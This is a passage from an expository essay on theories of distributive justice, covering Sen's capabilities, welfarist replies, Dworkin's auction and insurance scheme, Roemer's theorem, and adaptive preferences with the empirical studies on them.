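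The proposal shares Rawls's difficulty with weights. If one person can move about freely but eats poorly, and another eats well but cannot leave home, the evaluator needs an index to say who is worse off. Sen called this indexing problem serious and comparable to the one for primary goods. Where people's preferences broadly agree, they can rank some bundles of capabilities, but conventions about relative importance would have to settle the rest. The weights would therefore depend on the society, because those conventions do.

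Sen also presented equality of basic capabilities as only a partial guide to the part of morality that concerns equality. It does not cover the worker's complaint about exploitation or the woman's complaint about her wage. An evaluator could also put an index of basic capabilities to other uses, such as applying leximin to it or adding it up. Sen insisted that his case against utility and primary goods would stand even if readers rejected his alternative.

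### What welfarists could answer

Harsanyi had an answer to the torture case. In his essay in the collection edited by Sen and Williams, he based social utility on people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He excluded preferences arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are true preferences. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another.

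If the sadist's pleasure does not count, his utility under torture falls back to about 3 and the tax is clearly better. This remedy helps in few other cases. An employer may pay women less to save money, without any malice, and Paul's claim does not involve anyone's antisocial wishes. Even the prude may sincerely think he is protecting the lewd person. Sen and Williams objected that the exclusion comes from a moral judgement about what the preferences are for. An evaluator who makes this judgement uses the kind of information that welfarists were supposed to do without, but at an earlier stage, when she decides what to count as utility.

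Other contributors to the same volume adjusted utility to handle the reading case. James Mirrlees, an economist sympathetic to utilitarianism, suggested ignoring some of the distress people feel about what others do, when they could just decide not to be unhappy about it. Peter Hammond revised the figures further to take account of rights. He still called the result utility, but acknowledged that it might have little to do with people's preferences. Such adjustments can remove the conflict with liberty, but they do so by giving up the premise that everybody's actual preferences count.

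Paul's case is easier for welfarists who define well-being as broadly as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson do in *In Defense of Welfarism* (2002). On their definition, being unable to get about can make Paul's life worse even though he is cheerful, and leximin would again give him a larger share. A utilitarian would still have to ask whether the money improved his life more than Rosa's. So part of the disagreement is about words, because Sen would not call a measure that includes such objective facts "utility".

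The claim to equal pay is harder to fit into welfarism, because it is not about well-being, however well-being is defined. Blackorby and colleagues hold that one state can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. They argue that without this condition, an evaluator might recommend gestures that benefit nobody and perhaps harm everyone. They would therefore not count equal pay as an improvement if it left every person's life as good as before, with her dignity and her standing among her colleagues included.

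Blackorby and colleagues also proved that, on this view, facts other than utilities cannot affect the ranking. Suppose there is torture in state x but not in state y. Add two states without torture, z with the same utilities as x and w with the same utilities as y. Pareto indifference makes x and z equally good, and y and w equally good, so x must rank against y as z ranks against w. An independence condition carries the ranking of z and w over to a case in which x has the same utilities but no torture. Pareto indifference then ranks x and y as before, so the torture makes no difference. The proof is valid, but someone who thinks the tax better than the torture at equal utilities has already rejected Pareto indifference. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell had earlier argued more broadly against non-welfarist methods by appealing to unanimous preference.

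Welfarists can also defend rights as rules. Harsanyi's rule utilitarian asks which moral rule would produce the most utility if everyone knew about it. People who can count on promises and rights make plans and do useful work that they would otherwise not risk, so the best rules rarely allow exceptions for a small immediate gain. *Welfarism* (Ng 1981), a reply to Sen, likewise treated the ban on torture and the protection of liberty as principles that serve welfare in the long run through their effects on people's attitudes and on social harmony.

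This gives a welfarist strong reasons to oppose torture, oppression and exploitation in practice. But it doesn't answer Sen's cases as he described them, because the two states in each pair have equal utilities even after every long-run effect is counted. A welfarist may reply that such pairs hardly ever occur. That is a good reason for a government to trust welfarist methods in most decisions, but it doesn't show that only utility matters.

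Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, argued for this stronger claim. He starts from a world in which no being can feel happy or miserable, and holds that nothing in it would matter morally. He infers that whatever matters in our world must matter because of its effects on those feelings. But someone can agree that nothing would matter in a world without feeling and still deny that feelings measure how much each thing matters in ours. Sen and Williams had drawn a similar distinction, between requiring that somebody want or enjoy a thing before it counts at all and measuring its importance by how much they want or enjoy it. They also noticed that accepting only the requirement has an awkward result, since a liberty could be highly valuable while one person took the slightest pleasure in it and worthless as soon as that pleasure was gone.

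## Dworkin's equality of resources, 1981 onward

Rawls never said how much authority is worth in income, and his index gave a disabled person the same score as a healthy one with the same goods. Dworkin's two-part essay "What Is Equality?" (1981) offered a solution to both problems. The first part argues against equal welfare, largely because it would make society pay for costly tastes. The second sets out *equality of resources*, in which prices replace Rawls's index and a person's health and talents count among her resources, alongside her land and money.

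### The island auction

Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who want to divide an uninhabited island's resources equally. Giving each of them the same amount of every good would ignore their different tastes. Instead, each survivor gets the same number of clamshells, which are useless except as money, and an auctioneer puts everything up for sale. Bidders can ask her to split any lot into smaller ones. She adjusts the prices until every lot sells and nobody wants to run the auction again.

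The result must pass the *envy test*, meaning that nobody prefers another person's bundle of resources to her own. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of course notes, points out that "envy" is a technical term here for a preference between bundles, regardless of what anyone feels.

Suppose A and B have 100 shells each, and the island has 10 fish and 10 bottles of wine. A spends 80% of her shells on fish and the rest on wine, and B does the reverse. Together they spend 100 shells on each good, so each fish and each bottle costs 10 shells. A gets 8 fish and 2 bottles, and B gets 2 fish and 8 bottles. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle and chose not to.

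If C joins with 100 shells and the same tastes as A, spending on fish rises to 180 shells and spending on wine to 120, so a fish costs 18 and a bottle 12. A and C each get about 4.4 fish and 1.7 bottles, while B gets 1.1 fish and 6.7 bottles. B has more items than A, but all three bundles cost 100 shells and still no one envies another's bundle. A's share has shrunk more than B's because A and C both spend mostly on fish.

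Dworkin therefore values a person's share by what others give up for that person to have it, which depends on how much they wanted the things in it. The Pomona notes give the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan, which can equal a large ranch in Wyoming by this measure. Prices also provide the exchange rates that Rawls's index lacked, at least for things people can buy and sell.

### What the market adds to the envy test

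Economists used the envy test before Dworkin, including Duncan Foley in 1967 and Serge-Christophe Kolm in 1971. In 1974 Hal Varian called a division fair if it is free of envy and efficient, meaning that no other division would make somebody better off without making anyone worse off. Under standard assumptions, a market in which everyone starts with the same income produces such a division. An *Editors' Note* in *Economics and Philosophy*, which introduces Varian's later assessment of Dworkin, describes Dworkin's ideal as relying heavily on Foley's and Varian's work. Varian considered fairness in this sense only a minimal requirement, since it depends only on people's preferences and the total amount of goods.

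Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that Dworkin misunderstood the auction and that it has no conceptual connection with the envy test. The fish and wine example supports this. If A and B each take 5 fish and 5 bottles, neither envies the other, even without an auction. If A enters the auction with 150 shells and B with 50, every lot still sells, but B would prefer A's bundle. Equal purchasing power removes the envy, and trading makes the result efficient.

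Dworkin had another reason for the auction. Many divisions can pass the envy test, and someone who chose one arbitrarily might convert all the resources into goods that one survivor dislikes. In an auction, everyone's preferences help to determine the lots. This is a good reason to let people bid, but it doesn't justify markets in general. Heath also objects that the result holds only under highly idealised conditions, so equality creates no presumption in favour of markets. Even on the island, if two people each wanted a single dose of medicine more than everything else, one of them would be left envious whatever the prices.

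### Luck and insurance

Once the survivors begin to farm, trade and fall ill, some will prefer other people's bundles again. Dworkin accepts inequalities that come from people's choices, such as a decision to work longer hours. He divides inequalities that come from luck into two kinds. *Option luck* is how a gamble turns out when a person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it, and *brute luck* is how other risks turn out. He acknowledges that the difference is a matter of degree.

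Dworkin compares people's resources together with the gambles they took, so two people who start with the same money and place the same bet are still equal after one wins, even though the loser would rather have the winnings. Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck, which is the outcome of a gamble someone chose to take. An earthquake is brute luck, but if a homeowner could have insured her house against it and spent the money on a trip instead, her loss is option luck.

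Nobody can insure against a disability she already has at birth. One response is to compensate people fully for their disabilities. Arneson (1989) objected that no agency could offset every inborn difference in talent, and that it is not obvious how much compensation the less talented should get. If a blind person would rather have sight and no money than stay blind and own the whole island, no transfer can remove her envy.

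Dworkin proposed a *hypothetical insurance market* in which everyone has the same wealth and the same risk of each disability, and nobody knows who will turn out to have one. The government estimates how much cover people would buy on average in this market, charges everyone the premium as a tax, and pays the benefit to those who have the disability. To use invented figures, if one person in 100 is blind and people would insure for £20,000 a year, a premium of £200 a year from each of the 100 would fund the benefit, ignoring administrative costs.

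The scheme also limits what society has to pay, since Dworkin does not require the government to provide a treatment so expensive that people would not have insured for it. Andrew Williams counts this as an advantage in the first half of Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*. Leximin gives the worst off absolute priority however much others lose, and anyone who gives them only some priority has to judge how much. The insurance market sets the limit by the price of cover and what people would be willing to pay for it.

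### Talent, slavery and income tax

Unequal talents also lead to unequal bundles. The survivors could try to prevent this by auctioning the right to each person's labour along with the land and the fish. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, recounts why Dworkin rejected this. Suppose Adrian is a gifted farmer, Claude is not, and others would pay 90 shells for Adrian's labour and 5 for Claude's. Adrian must spend 90 of his 100 shells to control his own time. If he would rather write mediocre poetry than farm, he has only 10 shells' worth of other goods to live on, while Claude has 95. If he does not buy his labour, he must work for whoever does. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented and kept talents out of the auction. He also argued that Adrian would envy Claude, so the auction would fail the envy test.

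Miriam Cohen Christofidis disputes both claims in *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004). She argues that by departing from the envy test, Dworkin leaves the talented with an advantage that egalitarians cannot justify. If Adrian keeps his talent for nothing, Claude may well envy him.

Dworkin again turned to insurance to reduce this advantage. Before they know what their talents will be worth, the survivors buy cover against being unable to earn an income they choose. If the premium is a fixed sum, someone who buys the highest cover and turns out to have a film star's talents may have to act in films full time to pay it. Dworkin thought people would avoid this risk by choosing premiums that take a larger percentage of higher earnings, which would translate into a steeply progressive income tax. He expected prudent people to insure for a decent standard of living,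 but for less than the average income.

The rules for claiming are stricter. The insurer pays the difference between the insured income and what a person could earn, even if she earns less, and she has to prove that she cannot earn more. Dworkin thought people would accept these terms because they make the insurance cheaper.

Brown objects that the two sets of rules treat people unequally. Jane and John both insure for an income at the 30th percentile. Jane turns out to be able to earn at the 80th percentile and John only at the 30th. If Jane takes an easier job, her premium falls from 75% to 50% of her income, and if she works part time and earns as much as John, it falls to 25%. John gets no payout if he works less, because he could have earned the insured amount. To keep a decent standard of living, he has to work full time in the one kind of job that pays enough. Brown thinks survivors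 who considered this possibility would choose gentler rules for claims. Such rules would cost more, so whether survivors would choose them depends on how much income they would give up for a freer choice of work.

### When insurance leaves the disabled person with less

The insurance that the survivors choose might also be bad for those who turn out to be disabled. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004), in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, modelled Dworkin's market with two people, Andrea and Bob. Bob is disabled and needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to reach the same welfare. Each has an agent in the market who knows her client's attitude to risk but not whether the client will have Andrea's abilities or Bob's, which are equally likely. The agents have equal purchasing power, and they trade contracts that pay out in one case or the other.

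Let the total wealth be 1. In equilibrium, contracts for the two cases have the same price, so each agent in effect divides one unit of wealth between the two lives that her client might lead. If wealth W gives Andrea a welfare of √W, it gives Bob √(W/2). An agent who assigns a to life as Andrea and 1 − a to life as Bob maximises

½√a + ½√((1 − a)/2).

At the best division, a little more wealth would add the same welfare in either life. This requires a = 2(1 − a), so Andrea's share, a, is 2/3. Bob gets half as much wealth as Andrea, although he needs twice as much to reach the same welfare.

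| Andrea's wealth | Bob's wealth | Andrea's welfare | Bob's welfare | Average welfare |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The agents choose the top row because it has the highest average. Sen's utilitarian gave Paul less than Rosa for the same reason.

The result depends on people's attitudes to risk. If the agents' utility is the logarithm of their wealth instead of its square root, the same calculation gives Andrea and Bob half each. More cautious agents give Bob more than half, though never the two-thirds that would equalise welfare. Someone with logarithmic utility is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve her wealth, and many people would refuse that bet, so this much caution is not unusual.

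The kind of disability matters as well. Suppose Bob has to spend 0.2 on a wheelchair, after which money does as much for him as for Andrea. Cautious agents then give Andrea 0.4 and Bob 0.6, so each has 0.4 left after Bob buys the wheelchair. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, similarly finds that insurance works well for lost money and replaceable property, but not for bad luck that lowers well-being without making extra money more useful.

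Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2008), in *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*, repeated their conclusion that Dworkin's method conflicts with giving priority to the less able. The philosopher Michael Moehler defends choice behind a veil of ignorance and, according to Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Impartiality and Prioritarianism* (2016), denies that it generally has such results. The examples above are compatible with his view, since Bob sometimes gets the larger share. But an egalitarian who thinks Bob should never get less than Andrea cannot rely on the insurance market to ensure this.

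### From equal resources to equal welfare

Roemer also argued in *Equality of Talent* (1985) that equality of resources is not really an alternative to equality of welfare. In *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (1986), he proved that only one method of division, which equalises utilities, meets a set of conditions he considered necessary for equalising resources.

Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, discusses the example behind the theorem. Andrea and Bob eat corn, but Bob gets less utility from it because of his level of endorphins, a body chemical. Suppose Andrea gets 2 units of utility from each ear of corn, Bob gets 1, and they have 12 ears between them. Six each is an equal division if corn is the only resource. But if endorphins are a resource too, Andrea has more resources in total, and Bob seems entitled to extra corn. If Andrea gets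 4 ears and Bob gets 8, each has a utility of 8.

Roemer's conditions extend this reasoning to every economy. He describes an economy only by the amounts of its goods and the utility people get from them, without saying what the goods are. The method for dividing goods must work for all such economies, be efficient, and never lower anyone's utility when total resources grow. It must also be consistent between larger and smaller economies. Suppose the method has divided some of the goods in a larger economy, and the remaining goods give people the same utilities as the goods in a smaller one. The method must then divide those remaining goods the same way it divides the goods in the smaller economy.

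The argument relies mainly on the consistency condition. If two people get different utilities from the same goods, a theorist can always describe a larger economy in which a hidden resource, like the endorphins, accounts for the difference. Roughly, an equal division in the larger economy compensates for the hidden resource, and consistency then requires the same division in the smaller one.

Scanlon replied that these conditions are already welfarist. A defender of equal resources would not use utility to decide whether one bundle is larger than another. She also would not accept the consistency condition, which applies even when the two economies have different goods and no hidden resource exists. The condition makes sense if utility sums up everything relevant to justice, which she denies.

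Roemer concluded from the theorem that a theory of justice has to consider which goods people are dividing, and Scanlon agreed. Roemer did not conclude that society should equalise welfare. Defenders of equal resources therefore have to say what counts as a resource and why. If anything that affects utility counts, equality of resources coincides with equality of welfare. Scanlon would instead justify the list of resources by interests that people share despite their different preferences, such as food, shelter, education and the opportunity to practise a religion. Someone whose religion makes her feel guilty then has a claim to religious freedom, but not to compensation for the guilt. Like Rawls's list of primary goods, this list needs a defence that does not simply add up preferences.

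### Before and after the outcome

Dworkin's treatment of luck depends on when an evaluator applies the envy test. People with the same wealth who face the same risks have nothing to envy beforehand (*ex ante*), but once they know the outcome (*ex post*), the unlucky would rather have what the lucky have.

Fleurbaey rejects Dworkin's ex ante view. He describes a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet for a moment to feel the wind, crashes, and needs an operation he cannot afford. The motorcyclist may be responsible for taking off his helmet, but he did not control whether he crashed. Dworkin defended option luck as part of respecting people's preferences for riskier lives. Fleurbaey answers that hardly anyone wants to lose, even among people who like taking risks.

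He illustrates the choice with a society in which some people inherit money and others do not. In a version with 80 people, 32 inherit £100 each and the rest inherit nothing. The government redistributes the inheritances so that everyone has £40. Half of the people keep their money and the other 40 invest it. Of the investors, 30 double their money to £80 and 10 lose everything. Dworkin's view allows this result. A government that pooled the investors' returns would give each of them £60, so they would still benefit from investing but would not suffer from bad luck. Dworkin objected that nobody would gamble if winners had to share with losers, and that people who like gambling would lose a way of life they prefer. These objections are convincing for a casino, but less so for a business investment, which may be worth making for its average return alone.

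Michael Otsuka, the other contributor to *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, had argued in 2002 that Dworkin's own ideal requires an ex post test. People who insure against blindness and become blind will still envy the sighted if the insurance only partly makes up for the loss. In another of his examples, insurance against a terrible mental illness is very expensive and covers only a treatment that barely works. If scientists then discover a complete cure that cheap insurance covers, society seems to come closer to equality of resources. But an ex ante test does not capture this improvement, because the risks and the chance to insure were already equal before the discovery.

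Dworkin replied that the cure does not improve equality and only raises the new issue of whether everyone has the same opportunity to insure for it. He also rejected the ex post test because it could require a society to make everyone miserable when it cannot fully compensate the worst off. Williams adds that one can call a world with the cure more just in some sense and still hold that a society does no injustice by failing to provide what is beyond its power. This answers Otsuka if equality of resources is only a guide to what governments should do, but not if it is also used to rank states of affairs.

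Otsuka's second case concerns inheritance. Dworkin would subject gifts and bequests to a steep progressive tax, modelled on insurance against inheriting little. Some people would still start out richer than others. Otsuka asked why, if insurance makes that acceptable, we should not hand out unequal piles of clamshells at random before the auction and let people insure against getting a small one. Dworkin answered that bequests come from people who already own the money, and that taxing some ways of spending it more than others is also unequal. Williams finds this reply incomplete and argues that the survivors would not choose to enter the lottery, and that nobody has the authority to force it on them.

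Williams's main argument for the ex ante test comes from Dworkin's *principle of abstraction*, under which people should be free to use their resources as they wish, except where limits are needed to protect security or correct market failures. An auctioneer who sells land only in plots large enough for a stadium is unfair to people who want room for a tennis court. Similarly, a government that compensates all bad luck in full forces everyone to buy the same expensive insurance, including those who would rather take more risk and keep more of their money.

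Dworkin made a related argument about a disease that strikes some people at 40. If everyone has the same chance of getting it, each person can buy as much cover as they want, and he thought a great strength of insurance was that people can fit it to their own values. If everyone already knows who will get the disease, there is no insurance market, and he would give the victims the cover that people would have bought on average. But the victims do not choose this cover, so the policy lacks that strength. The same is true of disabilities present from birth. Fleurbaey adds that people who take real risks may at least enjoy their prospects before they lose, but nobody enjoys the prospects of a bet made before birth.

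## Preferences that adapt to deprivation, 1982 onward

Rawls expected citizens to fit their aims to a fair share of goods, and Dworkin let the survivors' tastes set the prices on his island. But people can also fit their aims to an unfair share. In a village where women have never been allowed to own land, a woman may stop wanting any. Anyone who checks only whether people have what they want will then find nothing wrong.

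### Elster's fox

The social theorist Jon Elster raised this problem for utilitarians in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, a 1982 essay in the Sen and Williams collection, and again in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. In the fable behind the title, a starving fox cannot reach some grapes and declares them too sour to eat. Elster pointed out that a utilitarian sees no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he could not have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him by appealing to his preferences.

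Elster called a preference *adaptive* if a person forms it through a process she does not notice, because an option is out of her reach. A woman who moves to the country may come to prefer country life simply because it is the life she has, and then prefer the city again if she moves back. If she had instead learned from experience that she prefers the country, her preference would be less likely to reverse.

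Elster also distinguished *character planning*, in which a person knows what she cannot have and deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy. He did not object to this. He noticed that planners usually come to think more highly of what they can get, while people like the fox devalue what they cannot get, often more than they need to.

Elster thought adaptive preferences were a poor basis for social choice because they are not autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never found a satisfactory test for telling them from planned ones. Colburn's own test is whether the person cannot be aware of what explains the preference. The fox in the fable, for example, could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew why he believed it. It is not enough that a preference forms unconsciously, since hardly anyone decides to become hungry or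 sleepy. Asking whether a person endorses her own wants also fails as a test. Marilyn Friedman described a wife who does not want to wash the dishes but, having grown up to value obedience, wants to be rid of that reluctance. Her reluctance seems more her own than the ideal she endorses.

### Contentment under lasting deprivation

Elster defines adaptive preferences by how they arise, without regard to how badly off the person is, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum considers the definition too broad for that reason. For example, as a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave up the ambition when she saw she couldn't achieve it. Short people give up on basketball in the same way, and are probably better off for it. Elster was more concerned with people under feudalism who did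 not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that he can distinguish their case from hers only with a theory of what people have a right to, which he did not offer.

Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) describes people who are used to inequality, do not know that society could change, or have resigned themselves to fate. It makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what they can get, because this saves them from constant disappointment. They may never have wanted anything better, unlike the fox in the fable, who wanted the grapes before he called them sour. Sen added that such attitudes help to keep people deprived. If a woman attaches little value to her own well-being, she is likely to get a worse deal when her household divides its food and work.

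Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they protected their food from flies, washed more often, and petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were also far more discontented. An evaluator who measured only contentment with living conditions might conclude that the programme had harmed them, yet they were pleased with the changes and would not have chosen to go back. Nussbaum learned about their earlier attitudes only in retrospect, so the case illustrates the argument but is weak evidence of how common such attitudes are.

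### What the argument establishes

Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What good is happiness?*, show how satisfaction can come apart from a person's own judgement of her life. In their model,

satisfaction = σ(f, R, A),

where f is the life a person leads, including her feelings, R is her ranking of possible lives, and A is her frame of reference, such as her own past and the people she compares herself with. Her answer to a survey depends on her satisfaction and also on disturbances, such as her mood that day or a sense that she ought to sound cheerful.

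A can change while R stays the same. Fleurbaey and colleagues imagine average inhabitants of Iceland, with a life expectancy of 81.5 years and an income of $36,510, and Sierra Leone, with 41.8 years and $806. Suppose each has become used to her situation and they are equally satisfied. Both may still strongly prefer the Icelander's life. If the Sierra Leonean were slightly more satisfied, maximin applied to satisfaction would require helping the Icelander, even though both judge the Icelander's life to be better.

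So reported satisfaction can rank a deprived person above a better-placed one, and no rule for combining satisfaction scores can correct this, because the scores do not contain the information about deprivation that a correction would need. That is enough to reject satisfaction as the sole measure of how well off people are, but not to disregard it, and Sen was willing to count the ability to be happy as one capability among others. The argument also needs a way to judge who is better placed that does not depend on satisfaction.

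The Icelander's and the Sierra Leonean's own preferences provide that ground, but the preferences of someone like the fox cannot, because he no longer wants what he lacks. A measure that uses people's preferences but not their satisfaction levels therefore avoids only part of the problem.

Welfarists have tried to deal with adapted preferences by correcting them. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 to count only desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated reflection on the facts, free from pressure, authority and evaluative language. One of his examples is a rich man who grew up poor during the Depression and still eats stale bread to save for old age. Brandt thought the man's exaggerated desire for money would diminish once he understood its cause. Nussbaum objects that nobody can call a desire exaggerated without some view of how much money it is reasonable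 to want. Brandt also hoped to remove prejudices, such as an aversion to marrying someone of another race, arguing that people get them from their culture rather than from experience. But people also learn their aversion to cruelty from their culture, so Brandt cannot discard one and keep the other without the kind of value judgement he meant to avoid.

### What surveys have found

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published it as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In Nussbaum's retelling, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, and no widow chose "indifferent". Widows in India tended to be especially deprived of food and health care, so Sen inferred that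 they had quietly accepted their condition.

The gap is very large, but adaptation is only one possible explanation. The survey asked people only once, so it cannot show whether anyone's standards had fallen. Nussbaum suggests that the widowers may have been unusually discontented because they had lost the person who looked after them. Age may also matter. Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* puts the average age gap between Indian husbands and wives at six years in more recent data, so widows may often be younger than widowers. Sen also reported that a rural Indian woman asked about her own welfare may answer for her family.

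Panel studies avoid some of these problems by interviewing the same people year after year. The psychologist Richard Lucas (2007) used two such studies to follow 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), who also used British data, found more adaptation. People regained about 50% of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one, so a score that fell from 5 to 4 after a severe disability would end at about 4.3. On either estimate, satisfaction scores still reflect the loss but may understate it.

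People seem to get used to higher incomes more readily than to lower ones. Rafael Di Tella, John Haisken-DeNew and Robert MacCulloch (2010) followed 7,812 people in Germany from 1984 to 2000 and found that most of the satisfaction they gained from a rise in income faded within four years. Burchardt (2004), in *One man's rags are another man's riches*, used ten years of British data to compare people with similar incomes but different income histories, and found that people adapted more to rising incomes than to falling ones.

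The largest study of poverty, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi's *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), found hardly any adaptation among almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the poorer they were, and stayed low for as long as they remained poor. In the 2014 version, they add that no particular cause of becoming poor explains this result. An earlier review by a different author, David Clark's *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* (2007), likewise concluded that people do not always adapt, and that where adaptation occurs it may do less damage than writers on development had supposed.

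These findings are evidence against the idea that poor people generally become content. They are weaker evidence about Sen's examples, because someone who becomes poor in Germany remembers a better life and lives among richer people. A person born into poverty in an isolated village may have neither point of comparison, and a panel survey cannot measure her satisfaction before poverty because she has always been poor.

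Researchers can, however, observe what happens when very poor people's conditions improve. Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga (2018) studied a field experiment that gave better houses to some extremely poor families in Latin America. The families' satisfaction rose substantially, but 60% of the gain had disappeared after about eight months. An evaluator who relied on satisfaction would therefore value the programme much less by then, even if the houses were just as sound.

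### Why a score may recover

Suppose a woman loses the use of her legs, and her life satisfaction falls from 8 to 5 and then climbs back to 7. The table gives four possible explanations for the recovery, and more than one may apply.

| What has changed | Example |
|---|---|
| Her feelings | She is no longer sad or frightened most days |
| Her use of the scale | She now compares herself with other patients, and calls a 7 what she used to call a 5 |
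| Her values | She cares less about hiking and more about music |
| Her circumstances | She has a better wheelchair and an accessible workplace |

If only her use of the scale has changed, her higher rating is not evidence that her life has improved. If her feelings have recovered, she has benefited, although she may still want to walk. If her values have changed, the case is harder to assess, because the change could be the fox's sour grapes, deliberate planning, or something she learned from living differently. If her circumstances have improved, she can do more than she could just after the injury, so this is not adaptation in Elster's or Sen's sense.

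A yearly satisfaction score cannot separate these causes. Researchers can check for changes in scale use by having respondents rate the same fictional person. Asking about feelings as they occur reduces the role of memory and comparison. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people report their moods on handheld computers over a week, and found little difference between the groups. This is good evidence that patients' feelings can adapt, but it does not show that patients are indifferent between dialysis and healthy kidneys.

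### Paternalism, bargaining and disability

Richard Layard, an economist who wants governments to promote happiness, argued in 2005 that those who set aside people's own feelings "play God". *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, a classical liberal article from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, makes a similar charge. It argues that Sen's doubts about whether choices reveal what people value leave room for a dangerous form of paternalism.

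Nussbaum answers that governments should aim at capabilities, which leaves a woman with access to a clinic free not to use it. She also draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that existing preferences are not a neutral starting point. For example, people value an item more once they own it, so the law influences what they want when it decides who owns what. These replies are a convincing answer to the fear that officials will force people to live in approved ways, but some paternalism remains, because somebody must still decide to pay for the clinic when the villagers might prefer to spend the money on a festival.

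The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), objects to the assumption that deprived people who accept their situation have impaired autonomy. Many of them know that an arrangement harms them and accept it because the alternatives are worse. A wife may eat last, knowing that she is hungry, because a quarrel could leave her without a home. Nussbaum, too, observes that what women say in the presence of oppression often differs from what they tell people they trust. Khader still thinks that a preference calls for a public response if it is incompatible with a basic level of flourishing and people would probably give it up under better conditions. But she wants development workers to establish this with the people concerned.

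A measure of people's options suits Khader's cases well because it can record that the wife cannot both eat properly and keep her home, without anyone having to diagnose her state of mind. A measure of what she eats would not show this trade-off, and a government that relied on it might ban the custom and leave her homeless.

Many disabled people object to the suggestion that their satisfaction results from adaptation. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people and reported that more than half of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that observers who explain such testimony away usually assume that being disabled makes a life worse, which is what they need to show. The same reasoning would let prejudiced observers dismiss the contentment of any group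 whose way of life they considered inferior.

A non-welfarist can accept much of this. The cheerful disabled man in Sen's 1979 example has a claim to help getting around even if his happiness is fully well founded. A measure of whether people can get around town, rather than whether they can walk, will also record an improvement when the town installs ramps. The objection is stronger when an evaluator combines several abilities into one score. In the earlier table, Ana, who uses a wheelchair, has a capability score of 45 and Ben has 90. She could agree with all the facts about what each of them can do and still deny that he is twice as well off, because she weights those abilities differently than the evaluator does.

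## Functionings and capabilities, 1985 onward

A capability score like Ana's 45 combines a record of what a person can do with a judgement about how much each ability is worth. Sen separated the two when he turned his 1979 sketch into a formal model, which he published in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). According to *Sen on well-being* (2011), this very short book takes up Aristotle's question of what happiness is.

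### From goods to capability sets

The model goes from the goods a person has to the lives she could lead, in four steps.

1. She has a bundle of goods, x, such as rice and a bicycle.
2. These goods have useful characteristics, c(x). Rice contains calories and a bicycle provides transport, whoever owns them.
3. She uses the characteristics in some way, f, and the result is a list of functionings, b = f(c(x)), such as how well nourished she is and how far she travels. What f can be depends on her body and surroundings, but also on her choices, since she can eat the rice herself or serve it to guests.
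4. She can usually choose among several bundles, X, and several ways of using them, F. Her capability set, Q, contains every b she could reach:

Q = {f(c(x)) : f in F, x in X}.

Two hypothetical people, Nadia and Omar, each have 10 coins a day. A 500-calorie portion of food costs one coin, and so does a bus trip. Nadia needs 2,000 calories to be fully nourished. Omar has a parasite and absorbs only half of what he eats, so he needs 4,000.

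| Portions | Bus trips | Nadia's nourishment | Omar's nourishment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 8 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

Nadia and Omar can buy the same bundles, so only f differs. Nadia can be fully nourished and take six trips, while Omar has to give up four of those to eat enough. Every combination open to him is also open to her, so her set is at least as good however much a trip is worth compared with food. Omar would need 14 coins to match what she can do with 10. A drug that killed the parasite would have the same effect without raising his income, so a measure of income would not register the improvement.

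In *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Tanner Lectures, Sen compared two poor men. One has a higher income and eats more, but a parasite and a fast metabolism leave him more undernourished than the other. Sen thought it obvious that the richer man does not have the higher standard of living.

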